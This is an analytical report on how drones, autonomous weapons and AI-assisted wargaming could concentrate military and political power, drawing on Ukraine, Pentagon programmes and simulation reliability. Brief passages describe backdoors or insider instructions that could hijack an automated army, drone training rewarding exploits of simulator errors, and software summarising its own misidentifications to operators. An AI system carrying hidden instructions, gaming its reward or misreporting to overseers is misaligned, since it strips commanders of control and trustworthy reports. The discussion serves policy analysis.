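# Drones, simulation and concentrated power: how advanced AI could shift military and political control

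## What do drones and simulation have to do with who holds power?

A drone is an uncrewed air, land or sea vehicle steered by a person or by software. Drones have become a main weapon of the war between Russia and Ukraine. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times on 30 September 2026, attributes about 70% of Russian casualties to drones but doesn't say whose estimate that is. A military simulation is a model of a conflict that planners run forward in time to see how a plan might turn out. If people or AI systems make the decisions of the opposing sides, the exercise is a wargame. Simulation-based planning means running many plans through such a model and choosing among them by their results.

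Drones could reduce the number of people an army needs to use force, and simulation could reduce the number it needs to plan. This matters politically because governments have always depended on the willingness of the people who fight and plan for them. Some writers on AI therefore expect power concentration, meaning that control over force, the state or the economy shifts to fewer people, with weaker checks on them. Others can point to Ukraine, which has used cheap drones to fight back against Russia despite having far fewer tanks and aircraft.

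### Why rulers have needed other people

In *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, the philosopher David Hume wondered why the many submit so easily to the few when force is always on the side of the governed. His answer was opinion, meaning that people obey because they think the government benefits them or has a right to rule. Hume allowed that a sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he still had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

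Governments depend on the cooperation of their security forces. A soldier can refuse an order, and an officer can leak a plan or take a unit over to the other side, though how often this happens and whether it changes the outcome are questions for historians and political scientists. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, describes two checks that come from this dependence. First, a government cannot do too much harm to its soldiers and police, or to the part of the population they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Second, security forces can refuse particular orders, collectively or individually. The paper also describes a slower effect. States that needed motivated soldiers and productive taxpayers had a reason to extend schooling and political rights,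 whereas governments that live off oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

Planners also matter because each of them learns something about an operation before it happens. A large operation needs staff officers to work out routes, fuel, timing and the other side's likely response. People preparing a coup, an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, need a workable plan, but anyone they bring in to improve it may inform on them. The same is true of a self-coup, in which the group that seizes power already governs.

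Machines could replace some of these people. A ruler does not have to persuade a drone that finds and strikes its own targets, or worry that software used to draft and test plans will take them to a journalist. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI systems do not form a power base of their own or challenge authority out of conviction, provided that their owners succeed in controlling them. Even a dictator currently relies on a coalition of supporters who can abandon him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of very rapid AI progress, argues that he could do without most of them if he had loyal machines in the army, the police and the bureaucracy.

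In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei imagines a vast force of armed drones coordinated by a powerful AI system, alongside a "virtual Bismarck" that advises its owner on diplomacy and military strategy. Amodei runs Anthropic, an AI company that supplies the US military and intelligence services, so he writes as an insider. His main fear is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", because one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

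Replacing soldiers with drones removes only some of the people who can refuse a ruler's orders. People still build, arm, repair and launch drones, and write and update their software. Automation therefore moves the power to refuse from many soldiers to fewer technicians and suppliers. It also creates ways to steal an army that do not exist with infantry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists backdoors, cyberattacks and instructions that an insider slips into the system. A ruler could have a perfectly obedient force and still not be sure whom it obeys. How much drones free a ruler from relying on people depends largely on the operator ratio, the number of people, including support staff, needed to run a given number of drones. If a thousand drones still take several thousand people to keep in the air, the ruler still needs the cooperation of a large group.

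### Why the same machines could spread power

The war in Ukraine supports the opposite conclusion, that drones can help the weaker side. Ukraine turned to inexpensive drones because it was short of conventional armour and aircraft, and they let it hit forces it could not have matched tank for tank. In June 2025, in an operation called Spiderweb, Ukrainian quadcopters struck airfields deep inside Russia, which would normally require long-range missiles or bombers. Even the United States, with the world's largest military budget, is worried about such weapons, and in September 2026 its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, spoke of the "proliferation of low-cost, high-precision strike".

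According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, defending against a drone swarm currently costs far more than the swarm. If that stays true, a great power's size becomes a burden as well as an advantage, because it has thousands of bases, depots and parked aircraft to protect. Rulers would also be harder to protect, since a palace guard fails if a single drone gets through. Hume's observation that force is on the side of the governed would then hold more firmly than before, because the governed outnumber the government and could afford drones.

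Cheap, competent AI advice on logistics, fortification or negotiation would also strengthen a small state or rebel movement far more than its larger opponent, which already has war colleges and planning staffs. Citizens could use the same kind of help to organise, document abuses or find the weak points in a government's case. Amodei himself accepts that drones have been key to defending Ukraine and that democracies have good reason to want AI help with strategy.

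He replies that countermeasures work only for those with comparably powerful AI. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so whoever is ahead might extend their lead until everyone else's drones are slower, fewer and easier to jam. He adds that a balance between states would not protect the people inside them, because several great powers could hold one another in check while each represses a population that has no powerful AI of its own.

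Because Ukraine is a state with an army and a treasury, its success is useful evidence about weak states facing strong ones, but not about citizens facing their own government, where it shows rather little. Amodei's reply assumes AI that nobody has yet, and it is much weaker if the leader's advantage does not compound or if capable systems remain widely available. Both arguments could be right, since a small country could use drones to hold off a larger neighbour while its own government comes to need fewer and fewer soldiers. The two sides differ mostly on factual questions: whether defence against drones becomes cheaper, who can get the best AI, and how many people an automated force still requires.

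### One strike, three kinds of human control

The fewer decisions a weapon leaves to people when it attacks, the fewer chances they have to refuse. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the usual starting point for definitions. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." In the directive, selecting a target means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack. Many drones are not autonomous weapons, because a pilot chooses everything they hit or because they are unarmed.

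Suppose that a reconnaissance flight spots a formation of enemy tanks near a river, and a brigade sends an armed drone to attack it.

With a human in the loop, the drone's software marks likely tanks on a screen, and an operator picks one. If jamming then cuts the radio link, the drone may steer itself through the last stretch, but the directive still classes the weapon as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. An operator who suspects that the vehicles are ambulances, or who does not want to fire, can prevent the attack by doing nothing.

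With a human on the loop, the drone picks the tank itself and begins its dive while the operator watches. The strike now goes ahead unless the operator stops it, which requires a quick decision and a working radio link.

With no human in the loop, the brigade gives the drone a search area and a description of the enemy's tanks, launches it and has no further contact with it. The drone finds something that fits the description and attacks it. The last person who could have refused is whoever launched the drone, perhaps half an hour earlier, without having seen the target.

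Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) roughly equates a human in the loop with the directive's semi-autonomous weapons, and a human on the loop with its operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Both the second and the third drone in the example are therefore autonomous weapons under US policy, because a weapon supervised by a human still counts as autonomous.

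An operator may approve an attack on a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, but not on a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model. This distinction is harder to apply when the target moves. Just Security gives the example of a formation that has scattered by the time the drones arrive, twenty minutes after anyone last saw it. The drones would have to identify which tanks in the area belonged to the original group, and it is unclear whether the commander's approval would still cover the tanks they hit.

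Using many drones at once also blurs these distinctions, especially in a swarm. A swarm is a group of drones that share information and adjust to one another, so a hundred drones that take off together and then fly separately are not a swarm. The American arms company Anduril describes its product as "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". If that sales description is accurate, one person could have to supervise dozens of simultaneous attacks. Nobody can weigh that many in a few seconds, so a person who is on the loop for one drone may be out of it for most of a swarm.

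An army can often choose how much control a human has over a drone's attacks. This affects who holds power, because if only an order keeps a person in the loop, whoever can change the order can also remove the person. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. The company markets it with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision to attack, which puts the human in the loop. Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, as able to find and attack targets with no operator. Israel's Harpy could already detect and destroy enemy radars without help in the early 1990s.

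### What exists, what is under test and what depends on better AI

The planning half of the argument rests mainly on general AI systems, above all language models, which learn from text and can answer questions, make plans and act through software tools. In early 2023 the best of them did little better than guessing on hard science questions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that by early 2025 they outscored people with doctoral training in the field. That result is now well over a year old and understates current systems. AI is also already used in espionage and war. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI-led cyberattacks had taken place at scale, including for state espionage, and Just Security cites the war in Iran, where AI automated or advised on steps before and after weapons were fired. AI's failures are most visible when it has to act in the physical world or against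 an opponent. In 2025 general-purpose robots were still very clumsy in unfamiliar settings. Autonomous weapons can still misread surroundings that their designers did not foresee, be hacked or attack the wrong target. A high score on science questions is also weak evidence that a system can plan a campaign against an enemy who is trying to deceive it.

Claims about drones and AI concern different time horizons, and much confusion comes from switching between them without saying so. The nearest horizon covers what armed forces have already fielded. The Department of Defense defines fielding as putting a weapon into operational use or making it available for that use, as opposed to testing, exercises or experiments. Ukraine's cheap strike drones meet this definition, and so does the V2U if Ukrainian intelligence has described it correctly.

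Current American plans mostly involve systems that are still being tested. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the command as still a concept, with a target date of 1 October 2027. Its four-star commander would need Senate confirmation, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation. The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in an October letter that they would use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. The letter gives no date for the start of operational testing, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* notes. Work has continued since then. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous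 Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the project's leadership had issued new guidance with deadlines.

Other possibilities depend on AI that surpasses human experts, including Amodei's army of millions or billions of coordinated drones and the dictator whose police and civil service consist of loyal machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that ten billion lethal drones, more than one for every person alive, would fit in a large aircraft hangar. Each would be the size of a large beetle, about 16 cubic centimetres, so together they would fill 160,000 of the hangar's roughly 250,000 cubic metres. Storage would therefore be no obstacle. Manufacturing the drones, keeping them charged and guiding each one to a person would need the better AI, and the calculation doesn't address who could do these things.

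Officials do not always distinguish current technology from future technology. In his September speech, Hegseth listed "superintelligence" among the things that have already made cheap precision strikes common, but the drones that made them common in Ukraine did not need it.

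## What can autonomous drones do today, and where do they still need people?

Most military drones still have a person flying them. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) says American military drones usually have at least one trained operator each, who steers constantly through all but the most basic tasks. Software has taken over some of this work, but much more at some stages of a mission than at others.

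### One attack drone, from launch to damage report

A crew might send a small quadcopter with a camera and an explosive charge towards a supply truck fifteen kilometres away. Before launch, somebody has found the truck, probably on video from a reconnaissance drone. Somebody has also charged the battery, fitted the explosive and chosen a route.

The drone first has to work out where it is. Satellite positioning signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out. The flight computer then has to rely on motion sensors, adding up accelerations to get speed and speeds to get position. A constant acceleration error *b* puts the drone off course by ½*bt*² after time *t*, so even an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts it off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten.

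A camera can correct most of this drift. Software tracks how features on the ground shift between frames and compares the view with stored aerial pictures to fix the drone's position on a map. This is easy over roads and villages but hard over snow, open water and identical fields. If the match fails, the pilot can still follow a road on the video.

Autonomy is harder for ground vehicles, because they have to find a path as well as work out their position. Overland AI, an American start-up, says its software maps terrain with onboard sensors and needs no satellite signal or prepared route, according to Army Recognition's *Overland AI to develop autonomous infantry squad vehicles*. But after a US Army assessment in 2024, Major General Glenn Dean, then in charge of the Army's ground combat vehicle programmes, said that industry was "nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy".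 Military Times' *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle* (2025) adds that the tests used trails and rough roads, not open country. Dean's remark is now two years old, and the Army was due to try newer prototypes with soldiers in May 2026.

Near the road, the drone has to recognise the truck. A neural network trained on labelled pictures draws boxes around objects in the video and scores how closely each one resembles a truck, a tank or a person. Even a good detector raises many false alarms where real targets are rare. Suppose it finds 90% of tanks and mistakes 1% of everything else for a tank, and the area holds five tanks and a thousand other objects. It would flag four or five tanks and about ten other objects. A person who checks each box can reject most of the mistakes by using information the detector lacks, such as where the front line runs or whether a village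 has been evacuated. Without that person, the army has to accept the errors or require a score so high that the drone misses most of its targets.

The radio link often fails in the last few hundred metres because vehicles carry jammers, and trees and hills block the signal as the drone descends. Final guidance lets the drone complete the attack without the link. The pilot marks a target such as a truck on the screen while the link still works, and software then follows that patch of the image and steers to keep it centred until impact. The software can lose the truck behind a barn or in smoke, or switch to a similar vehicle nearby. If a bus pulls up beside the truck after the link fails, nobody can call the drone off. A drone that trails a thin optical fibre doesn't need a radio link, so the pilot keeps control until impact, but the fibre can snag and limits the drone's range.

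Final guidance also changes how many drones and crews an army needs. If a drone has probability *p* of hitting, an army uses 1/*p* drones on average for each hit. Raising *p* from 20% to 50%, for example, would cut the drones needed per hit from five to two, and would also cut the flights, batteries and explosives. This could save more labour than letting one pilot fly two drones at once, even though a person still picks every target.

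After a strike, someone still has to assess the damage. The attacking drone is gone, so a second one films the result. Ukrainian units upload the video to Delta, the army's digital battlefield system, and Brave1, a government defence-technology organisation, verifies it. Units earn points for verified hits and spend them on more drones and other equipment, as Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) explains. This gives crews a good reason to film every strike, but also a reason to claim doubtful hits, which makes the human check more important.

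Some companies say their software can run the whole sequence. Scout AI, another American start-up, has published footage in which a person gives an order and its Fury software does the rest. NextGenDefense describes ground vehicles moving to hidden positions and launching drones, one of which strikes the target while another watches and writes a report. According to Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control*, a human supervises throughout. A company's film of a successful mission doesn't show how often such missions fail.

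### Learning to fly in a simulator

Engineers can't write a rule for every gust of wind, so they can let software learn to fly by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. A neural network controls a virtual drone in a simulator. At each step the network receives sensor readings and sets the motor speeds, and the simulator returns a reward, perhaps a point for each metre gained and a large penalty for a crash. Training adjusts the network to raise its expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. Thousands of virtual drones can practise at once, and their crashes damage no hardware.

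Drones can learn to coordinate in much the same way. Several virtual drones fly together and share one reward, which they might earn by searching an area quickly without colliding. Each receives only its own sensor readings and any messages the others send. After enough practice, they may divide the area among themselves without an engineer specifying how.

A neural network trained in simulation learns to fly the simulated drone, but a real one has worn propellers, a sagging battery and an explosive charge that hangs slightly off centre. If a camera image arrives a twentieth of a second late, a drone flying at 20 metres per second has already moved a metre. Training can even reward a manoeuvre that works only because of a mistake in the simulated physics. For groups of drones, the most common false assumption is probably that messages arrive. Drones that learned to divide up a search over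 a perfect radio network may all fly to the same place once a jammer cuts it.

Engineers reduce these failures by varying the wind, weight, lighting and message delays between simulated practice flights, so that the real world looks like one more variation. They also correct the model with data from real flights. This works for conditions that the engineers thought to vary, but less well against an enemy who looks for ones they missed, such as a new decoy or jamming method. Dean made a similar point about ground vehicles, saying it is hard to build software that can identify everything it might encounter. People therefore still have to fly test missions, collect the failures and retrain the software, and in a war they may have to do this every few weeks.

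### When many drones become a swarm

In most attacks with many drones, people coordinate every aircraft, either live or through a programme written beforehand. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, calls this "drones en masse", though newspapers call almost any such attack a swarm. In an actual swarm, the drones coordinate with each other, so if one crashes, the rest can close the gap, which a pre-programmed formation cannot do.

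Kallenborn gives the thousand drones that drew pictures in the sky at the 2018 Winter Olympics as an example of a swarm. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that such shows follow a fixed routine. If so, they are mass launches rather than swarms by Kallenborn's definition. The institute says the same of well-known attacks on a Russian airbase and Saudi oil facilities, where the drones did not communicate with one another. In January 2017, the US Department of Defense tested a real swarm of 103 tiny unarmed drones that made decisions collectively.

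Jamming the radio links between drones can break up a swarm, but it has no effect on a mass launch in which the drones don't communicate with each other. A mass launch is also much easier to organise, since anyone can buy ordinary drones and fly them at the same time. But people have to do all the coordinating, and they soon have too much to keep track of.

Kallenborn considers the exchange of information the main limit on a swarm's size. If every drone communicates with every other, *n* drones need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links: 45 for ten drones, 4,950 for a hundred and almost half a million for a thousand. Engineers can avoid this growth by having each drone communicate only with its nearest neighbours. With six neighbours each, a thousand drones need about 3,000 links, but information then takes many hops to cross the swarm, and drones at one end may act on old information. A central hub is simpler,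 but the enemy can destroy it. Batteries and onboard computers set further limits, since a drone that carries more computing power carries less explosive or flies a shorter distance.

Spreading decisions across the swarm makes it harder to jam but also harder to control. The swarm's behaviour emerges from many small local reactions, so it is hard to predict, and the Lowy Institute argues that such a swarm therefore cannot be fully verified before use. A commander would then be approving a general kind of behaviour, with only a rough idea of which drone will attack what.

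Armed swarms tested in public have so far been small. On 8 January 2026 the Pentagon flew one lead drone and three expendable attack drones, which struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator of the official video said the lead drone would identify what to hit. But Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that one human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Even though this was a publicized test, viewers could not tell from the video whether a person or the software had chosen the targets. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress from the same month, projected that swarming would still need further advances in AI or communications before armed forces could deploy it.

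### What Ukraine's figures show

The war in Ukraine shows how much damage drones can do while people still do most of the flying. The Ukrainian General Staff reported that 46,230 Russian soldiers were killed or wounded too badly to return in September 2026, 32,739 of them (71%) by drones. Reuters published a similar figure that month, 70%, without attributing it. The defence ministry counted 302,000 killed or severely wounded by drones from January to late October, or roughly 30,000 a month.

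These are one side's figures for the other side's losses. Video makes them better than a guess, but it rarely shows whether someone who fell has died, and allies have to trust that the footage was checked properly. In January, a Latvian intelligence service, the SAB, similarly estimated that drones account for 70–80% of deaths and injuries, according to hirado.hu's *Ukrajnai háború* (2026), a Hungarian report that relies on Politico. Latvia supports Ukraine and may well draw on Ukrainian data, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. President Zelensky's figure of over 80% isn't comparable because it covers Russian targets destroyed, which include equipment as well as people.

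Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*, reports that Ukraine's drone forces killed or wounded 2,699 Russian infantry in the first five days of October. Their commander, Robert Brovdi, argues that the true toll is higher because his units count only losses verified in Delta. He may be right, although double counting is also possible when several crews attack the same group of soldiers.

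Drones have changed how the Ukrainian and Russian armies fight. A Ukrainian military spokesman said in September that the zone in which drones can reliably find and hit targets had reached 20 kilometres, and that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults. Yet the SAB concluded that drones make a strategic breakthrough less likely for either side. Drones can kill most of the soldiers who approach a position, but both armies still send infantry to take one.

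The figures are much less useful for judging autonomy. Zelensky's count of 819,737 Russian targets hit by drones in 2025 leaves out how many drones missed, so it can't be used to calculate a hit rate or to compare drones with and without final guidance. The casualty totals also don't separate strikes that a pilot steered to the end from strikes that software finished. The 71% is therefore not a measure of what autonomous weapons can do.

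Attacks that no human approved are even harder to document. Video of a strike looks the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target, and any proof is in software logs that are destroyed with the drone. Investigators can take apart a captured drone to establish what it could have done, and Ukrainian intelligence's description of Russia's V2U rests on this kind of evidence. But showing that a drone can attack without an operator does not prove that it did so on a given day. An army that says a person approved every strike can seldom prove it to outsiders either.

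### Replicator's troubles

The United States tried to buy large numbers of autonomous drones before the software was ready. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, launched the Replicator programme to field thousands of uncrewed aircraft, boats and other vehicles within two years, mainly to deter China. The drones had to be cheap enough to lose, and they had to work together over long distances even when radio and satellite signals were jammed.

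By the summer of 2025 Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones, according to a former official. Hicks and Sherman (2026), who helped run the programme, give a similar figure in *Move Fast and Scale* and add that thousands more were on contract. They say the programme was on track when they left office in January 2025, but that they do not know whether it met its goal. Hicks has an obvious interest in how the programme is judged, but this admission is candid. Late delivery would in any case be the lesser problem.

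The failures in the field were more serious. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing participants, that software on several boats had misidentified or missed objects at a demonstration in California the month before. Another boat lost its rudder and drifted away. In Project Kahuna, a 2024 exercise in the Pacific, drones from different makers were linked by Anduril's software. They sometimes struggled to coordinate and carry out tasks when the operator could not see them, which is when autonomy is supposed to help.

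An Army intelligence centre suggested that communications jamming would leave the Switchblade 600 vulnerable. The Replicator programme bought this flying bomb, which costs around $100,000, in quantity. Its maker, AeroVironment, says that newer versions do much better after years of work in Ukraine, but the Army reportedly declined to buy them for Replicator because that would have caused delays. The Journal's report concerns only this drone, although Newsmax extended the finding to "many systems".

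Navy tests of autonomous boats went wrong in similar ways. Reuters reported that one boat stalled off California in July 2025, and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the vessel towing it, throwing the captain into the water. StratNews Global, citing the Reuters investigation, attributes both accidents to software failures combined with human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and third-party autonomy software. A boat and its autonomy software can each work separately and still be dangerous when combined.

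Participants quoted by the Journal called the California demonstration a success and said that tests exist to find such faults. That is a fair defence of a single accident, but a less convincing one for a programme that bought around a dozen kinds of system, three of which were unfinished or merely a concept when it chose them. An opinion article in Defense One (2026) says that perhaps the most critical failure was not buying software that could direct large groups of different drones. The Pentagon knew about this gap but bought hardware first. Hicks and Sherman describe a second round of purchases that put special emphasis on such software, and by late 2024 the Pentagon had chosen seven companies to supply it.

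### One operator for a mixed fleet

The next attempt starts with the software. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology companies, offered up to $100 million in prizes for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. The unit's partners were the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had taken over Replicator's work. A commander would speak or type orders in ordinary language, and the Orchestrator would turn them into detailed instructions for a group of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles.

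An order could be as simple as telling five boats to take up a formation. In a harder example from the guidance to companies, vehicles must hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". To carry out this order, the software has to translate the sentence into positions and power settings for each vehicle, decide which sensors will watch the line, and recognise a threat when one appears. The last step involves all the difficulties of target recognition, which remain even if a language model understands the sentence perfectly.

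The Orchestrator also has to keep working when the connection drops. The guidance requires it to show operators which vehicles they can still reach, so that they don't think they control vehicles they have lost contact with. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the autonomous warfare group, said in the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) that the human must always understand "what the system is doing and why". This will be difficult to guarantee. An operator with twenty vehicles in five places can read a summary of what they are doing, but the same software writes that summary. If the software has misidentified a fishing boat as a warship, the summary will probably repeat the error.

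The competition's rounds get harder, and companies that fail one are eliminated. In November 2026, ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* described live testing in which evaluators check whether each entry reduces the operator's workload and can handle different kinds of vehicle. The Pentagon plans to publish results once the competition ends. Until then, having one person command a large mixed fleet in combat remains a funded but unproven goal. The best available comparison is Project Kahuna, where a simpler version of the task went poorly.

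### How many people does a drone need?

Even a perfect Orchestrator would replace only the operators. If one operator controls *n* drones, and each drone needs *s* other people to find targets, load explosives, launch, repair and resupply it, the number of people per drone is 1/*n* + *s*. If *s* is two, each drone needs three people when it has its own operator, 2.25 when an operator controls four drones, as in the Pentagon's January test, and 2.01 when an operator controls a hundred. Once each operator controls a few drones, more autonomy barely reduces the number of people needed unless machines also take over the support work.

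Ukraine offers a rough check against real units. Brovdi told The Economist that his drone forces cause more than a third of Russian losses with only 2% of Ukraine's military personnel. Dagens' *Up to 9 out of 10 Russian soldiers killed before even reaching* (2026) repeats the claim. His later figures support it only in part. The 2,699 casualties in early October average 540 a day, which is 35% of the average daily Russian losses from all causes in September. But that rate was 39.7% above his units' September rate, which must have been near 390 a day, or about 25% of Russian losses that month.

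Drones as a whole caused about 71% of Russian losses, so crews outside Brovdi's command caused more than half of the drone casualties, or close to half using the higher of the October and September rates. If those crews need as many people per casualty as his do, Ukraine's drone forces make up about 4–6% of its personnel. The true share is probably higher, because a specialised branch tends to have the best pilots and equipment.

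If Ukraine has between 800,000 and a million people in uniform, Brovdi's 2% is 16,000 to 20,000 people, or roughly thirty to fifty for every Russian soldier they kill or wound in a day. That works out to six to ten people for each drone launched per day if each casualty takes five drones, and three to five if it takes ten. The real number is probably lower, because crews also attack vehicles and other targets. The 2% presumably includes many of the branch's own mechanics, drivers and analysts, though Brovdi doesn't break it down by job. It leaves out the factory workers who build the drones, the people in other services who supply intelligence, and the infantry who keep Russian soldiers away from the launch sites.

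These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but they are nowhere near one person commanding an army. American planners are also uncertain, and the Congressional Research Service lists the number of people needed to operate thousands of drones among the open questions for Congress. Army Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to create new military careers in the field along with the command. When a pilot flies several drones a day, piloting accounts for less than one of the people needed for each launch. To replace most of the others, an army would have to automate carrying, arming and repairing drones, which the Orchestrator does not attempt.

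## How does simulation-based military planning work, and how far can it be trusted?

Simulation could replace some of the staff officers who plan an operation, much as drones could replace some of the soldiers who carry it out. Whether a commander could safely rely on a simulation depends on how it produces its results.

### From an aim to a plan

Suppose planners want to knock out a radar at an enemy airbase. They first turn this aim into a condition a computer can check, such as at least five drones reaching the radar. Then they draw up candidate plans, or have software generate thousands by varying the route, launch time, number of drones and use of decoys.

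A combat model simulates each plan in small time steps. At each step it moves the drones, calculates which ones the defenders could detect, and uses a random number to determine whether a shot hits. A plan may succeed once by luck, so the computer runs each plan many times and records how often it succeeds. The planners score the plans on these results, study the runs in which the best plans failed, revise those plans and run them again.

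The simulation also has to include the defenders' responses. If the defenders do the same thing in every run, the search will find a plan that beats that one response and perhaps no other. A wargame reduces this risk because people or AI systems decide how the defenders respond.

The choice of score matters as much as the model. Someone has to decide how many drones the radar is worth and how to count deaths among the people who live beside the base. If the score leaves out those deaths, a plan that kills fifty civilians ranks the same as an equally effective plan that kills none.

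### Twenty drones and one wrong number

Say the planners send twenty drones, and each has a 30% chance of getting through. If one drone's fate doesn't affect another's, the probability that at least five arrive is

P = Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 5 to *k* = 20,

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to pick which *k* drones arrive. The answer is 76%.

This sum is simple enough to do without a simulation, but a simulation would reach the same figure by running the raid many times. After *N* runs, the standard error of the estimate is √(P(1 − P)/*N*). With ten thousand runs, that is about 0.4 percentage points, so the estimate will almost always fall within one percentage point of 76%.

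But if each drone's real chance is 20%, the raid succeeds only 37% of the time. The simulation still gives 76%, and running it a million times would make that figure more precise but no more accurate. The planners would have needed 31 drones to reach the 76% chance they expected.

The only remedy is evidence from outside the simulation, which is expensive. To estimate the 30% figure to within five percentage points, an army would have to observe about 320 comparable flights against real defences. Ukraine flies that many quickly, but a country planning for a kind of war it has never fought has to take the number from tests or other countries' wars, or guess.

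Assuming that the drones succeed or fail independently can be just as misleading. Suppose the enemy has a jammer that works half the time. Each drone has a 10% chance of success when the jammer works and a 50% chance when it fails. The average is still 30%, but the raid now succeeds only 52% of the time because the drones tend to fail together.

Comparing many plans adds a further problem, which decision theorists call the optimiser's curse. If a hundred plans all have a true success rate of 50%, and a model's estimates are typically off by ten points in either direction, the top-ranked plan will show a success rate of around 75%, because it is the plan the model overestimates most. Using a faster computer to compare more plans makes this worse, unless planners test the top plan against different assumptions or a different model.

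### Joining physics to language

Traditional combat models use equations and measured values for physical quantities, such as how far away a radar can detect targets, how fast a missile flies and how much fuel an aircraft burns. Engineers can check many of these on a test range. Equations are much less useful for predicting whether a garrison will surrender or a president will retaliate. Language models have roughly the opposite strengths. They can fluently play a defence minister or a staff officer and propose moves that nobody programmed, but nothing in them guarantees that those moves are physically possible, for example that tanks could cover the distance in the time allowed.

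The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, which does research for the US military, describes in *GenWar Sim* how it has linked language models to the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM), a physics-based combat model that the US government owns. A user says something like "I'd like to attack here", and GenWar Sim turns the order into commands that AFSIM can execute. AFSIM calculates the result, and a language model explains it in ordinary words.

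This should stop a language model from inventing a victory that is physically impossible. But the model may still misread the order before the simulation runs, or summarize the result afterward in a way that hides why it happened. AFSIM's results also depend on its data. If the entry for an enemy jammer is wrong, the model's account of the battle will be wrong too, even though it reads fluently.

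According to Army Times, APL planned to open a GenWar lab in Maryland in 2026, where AI agents would serve as advisers or enemy leaders in exercises with human players, and sometimes play both sides. If an expert rules a move unrealistic, the players can go back a turn and try another. Kevin Mather, who heads the lab, doesn't claim that the AI players make optimal decisions. He says they offer "70% to 80% solutions" that help people learn faster, though those percentages are not a measured success rate.

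APL also advertises that even novices can use GenWar Sim to explore courses of action. A leader with such a tool would need fewer modelling specialists. But specialists are the people most likely to notice that the 30% was a guess, so a small, secretive planning group might get its plans faster and trust them more than it should.

The Pentagon wants similar tools in working headquarters. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit announced a project called Thunderforge. The company Scale AI leads the development of its AI agents, which are meant to help staff draft plans for operations and test them in wargames, starting with the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The announcement doesn't show whether the resulting plans are any better.

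Public claims about Chinese systems also tend to be about speed. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had built a system on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, that assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. That speed establishes little because, as the raid example shows, 10,000 runs can produce a precise result without testing the assumptions behind it. The figure comes from the system's developers and is not evidence that Chinese headquarters plan operations this way.

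The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) gives a more candid account of a trial, a wargame called Frontlines of Rasputitsa that staff held on 28 November 2025. They first let AI play the whole game alone, and it told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. When people joined in, the AI was good at teaching the rules but worse at carrying them out accurately. Staff then rewrote the rules in a structured format, and the AI followed them much better. The paper gives no scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear, but the trial supports APL's approach of letting conventional software enforce whatever it can check.

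### Do language models decide as people do?

Rules are the easier part of a simulation. If a language model plays an enemy president, planners also need to know whether its choices resemble a real president's.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with human players in a two-move wargame between the United States and China. The models and the humans agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or just to give the team's decision. The models also failed to reproduce the effects of the players' backgrounds and personal preferences, which is a serious weakness if planners want to use them to imitate a particular leader.

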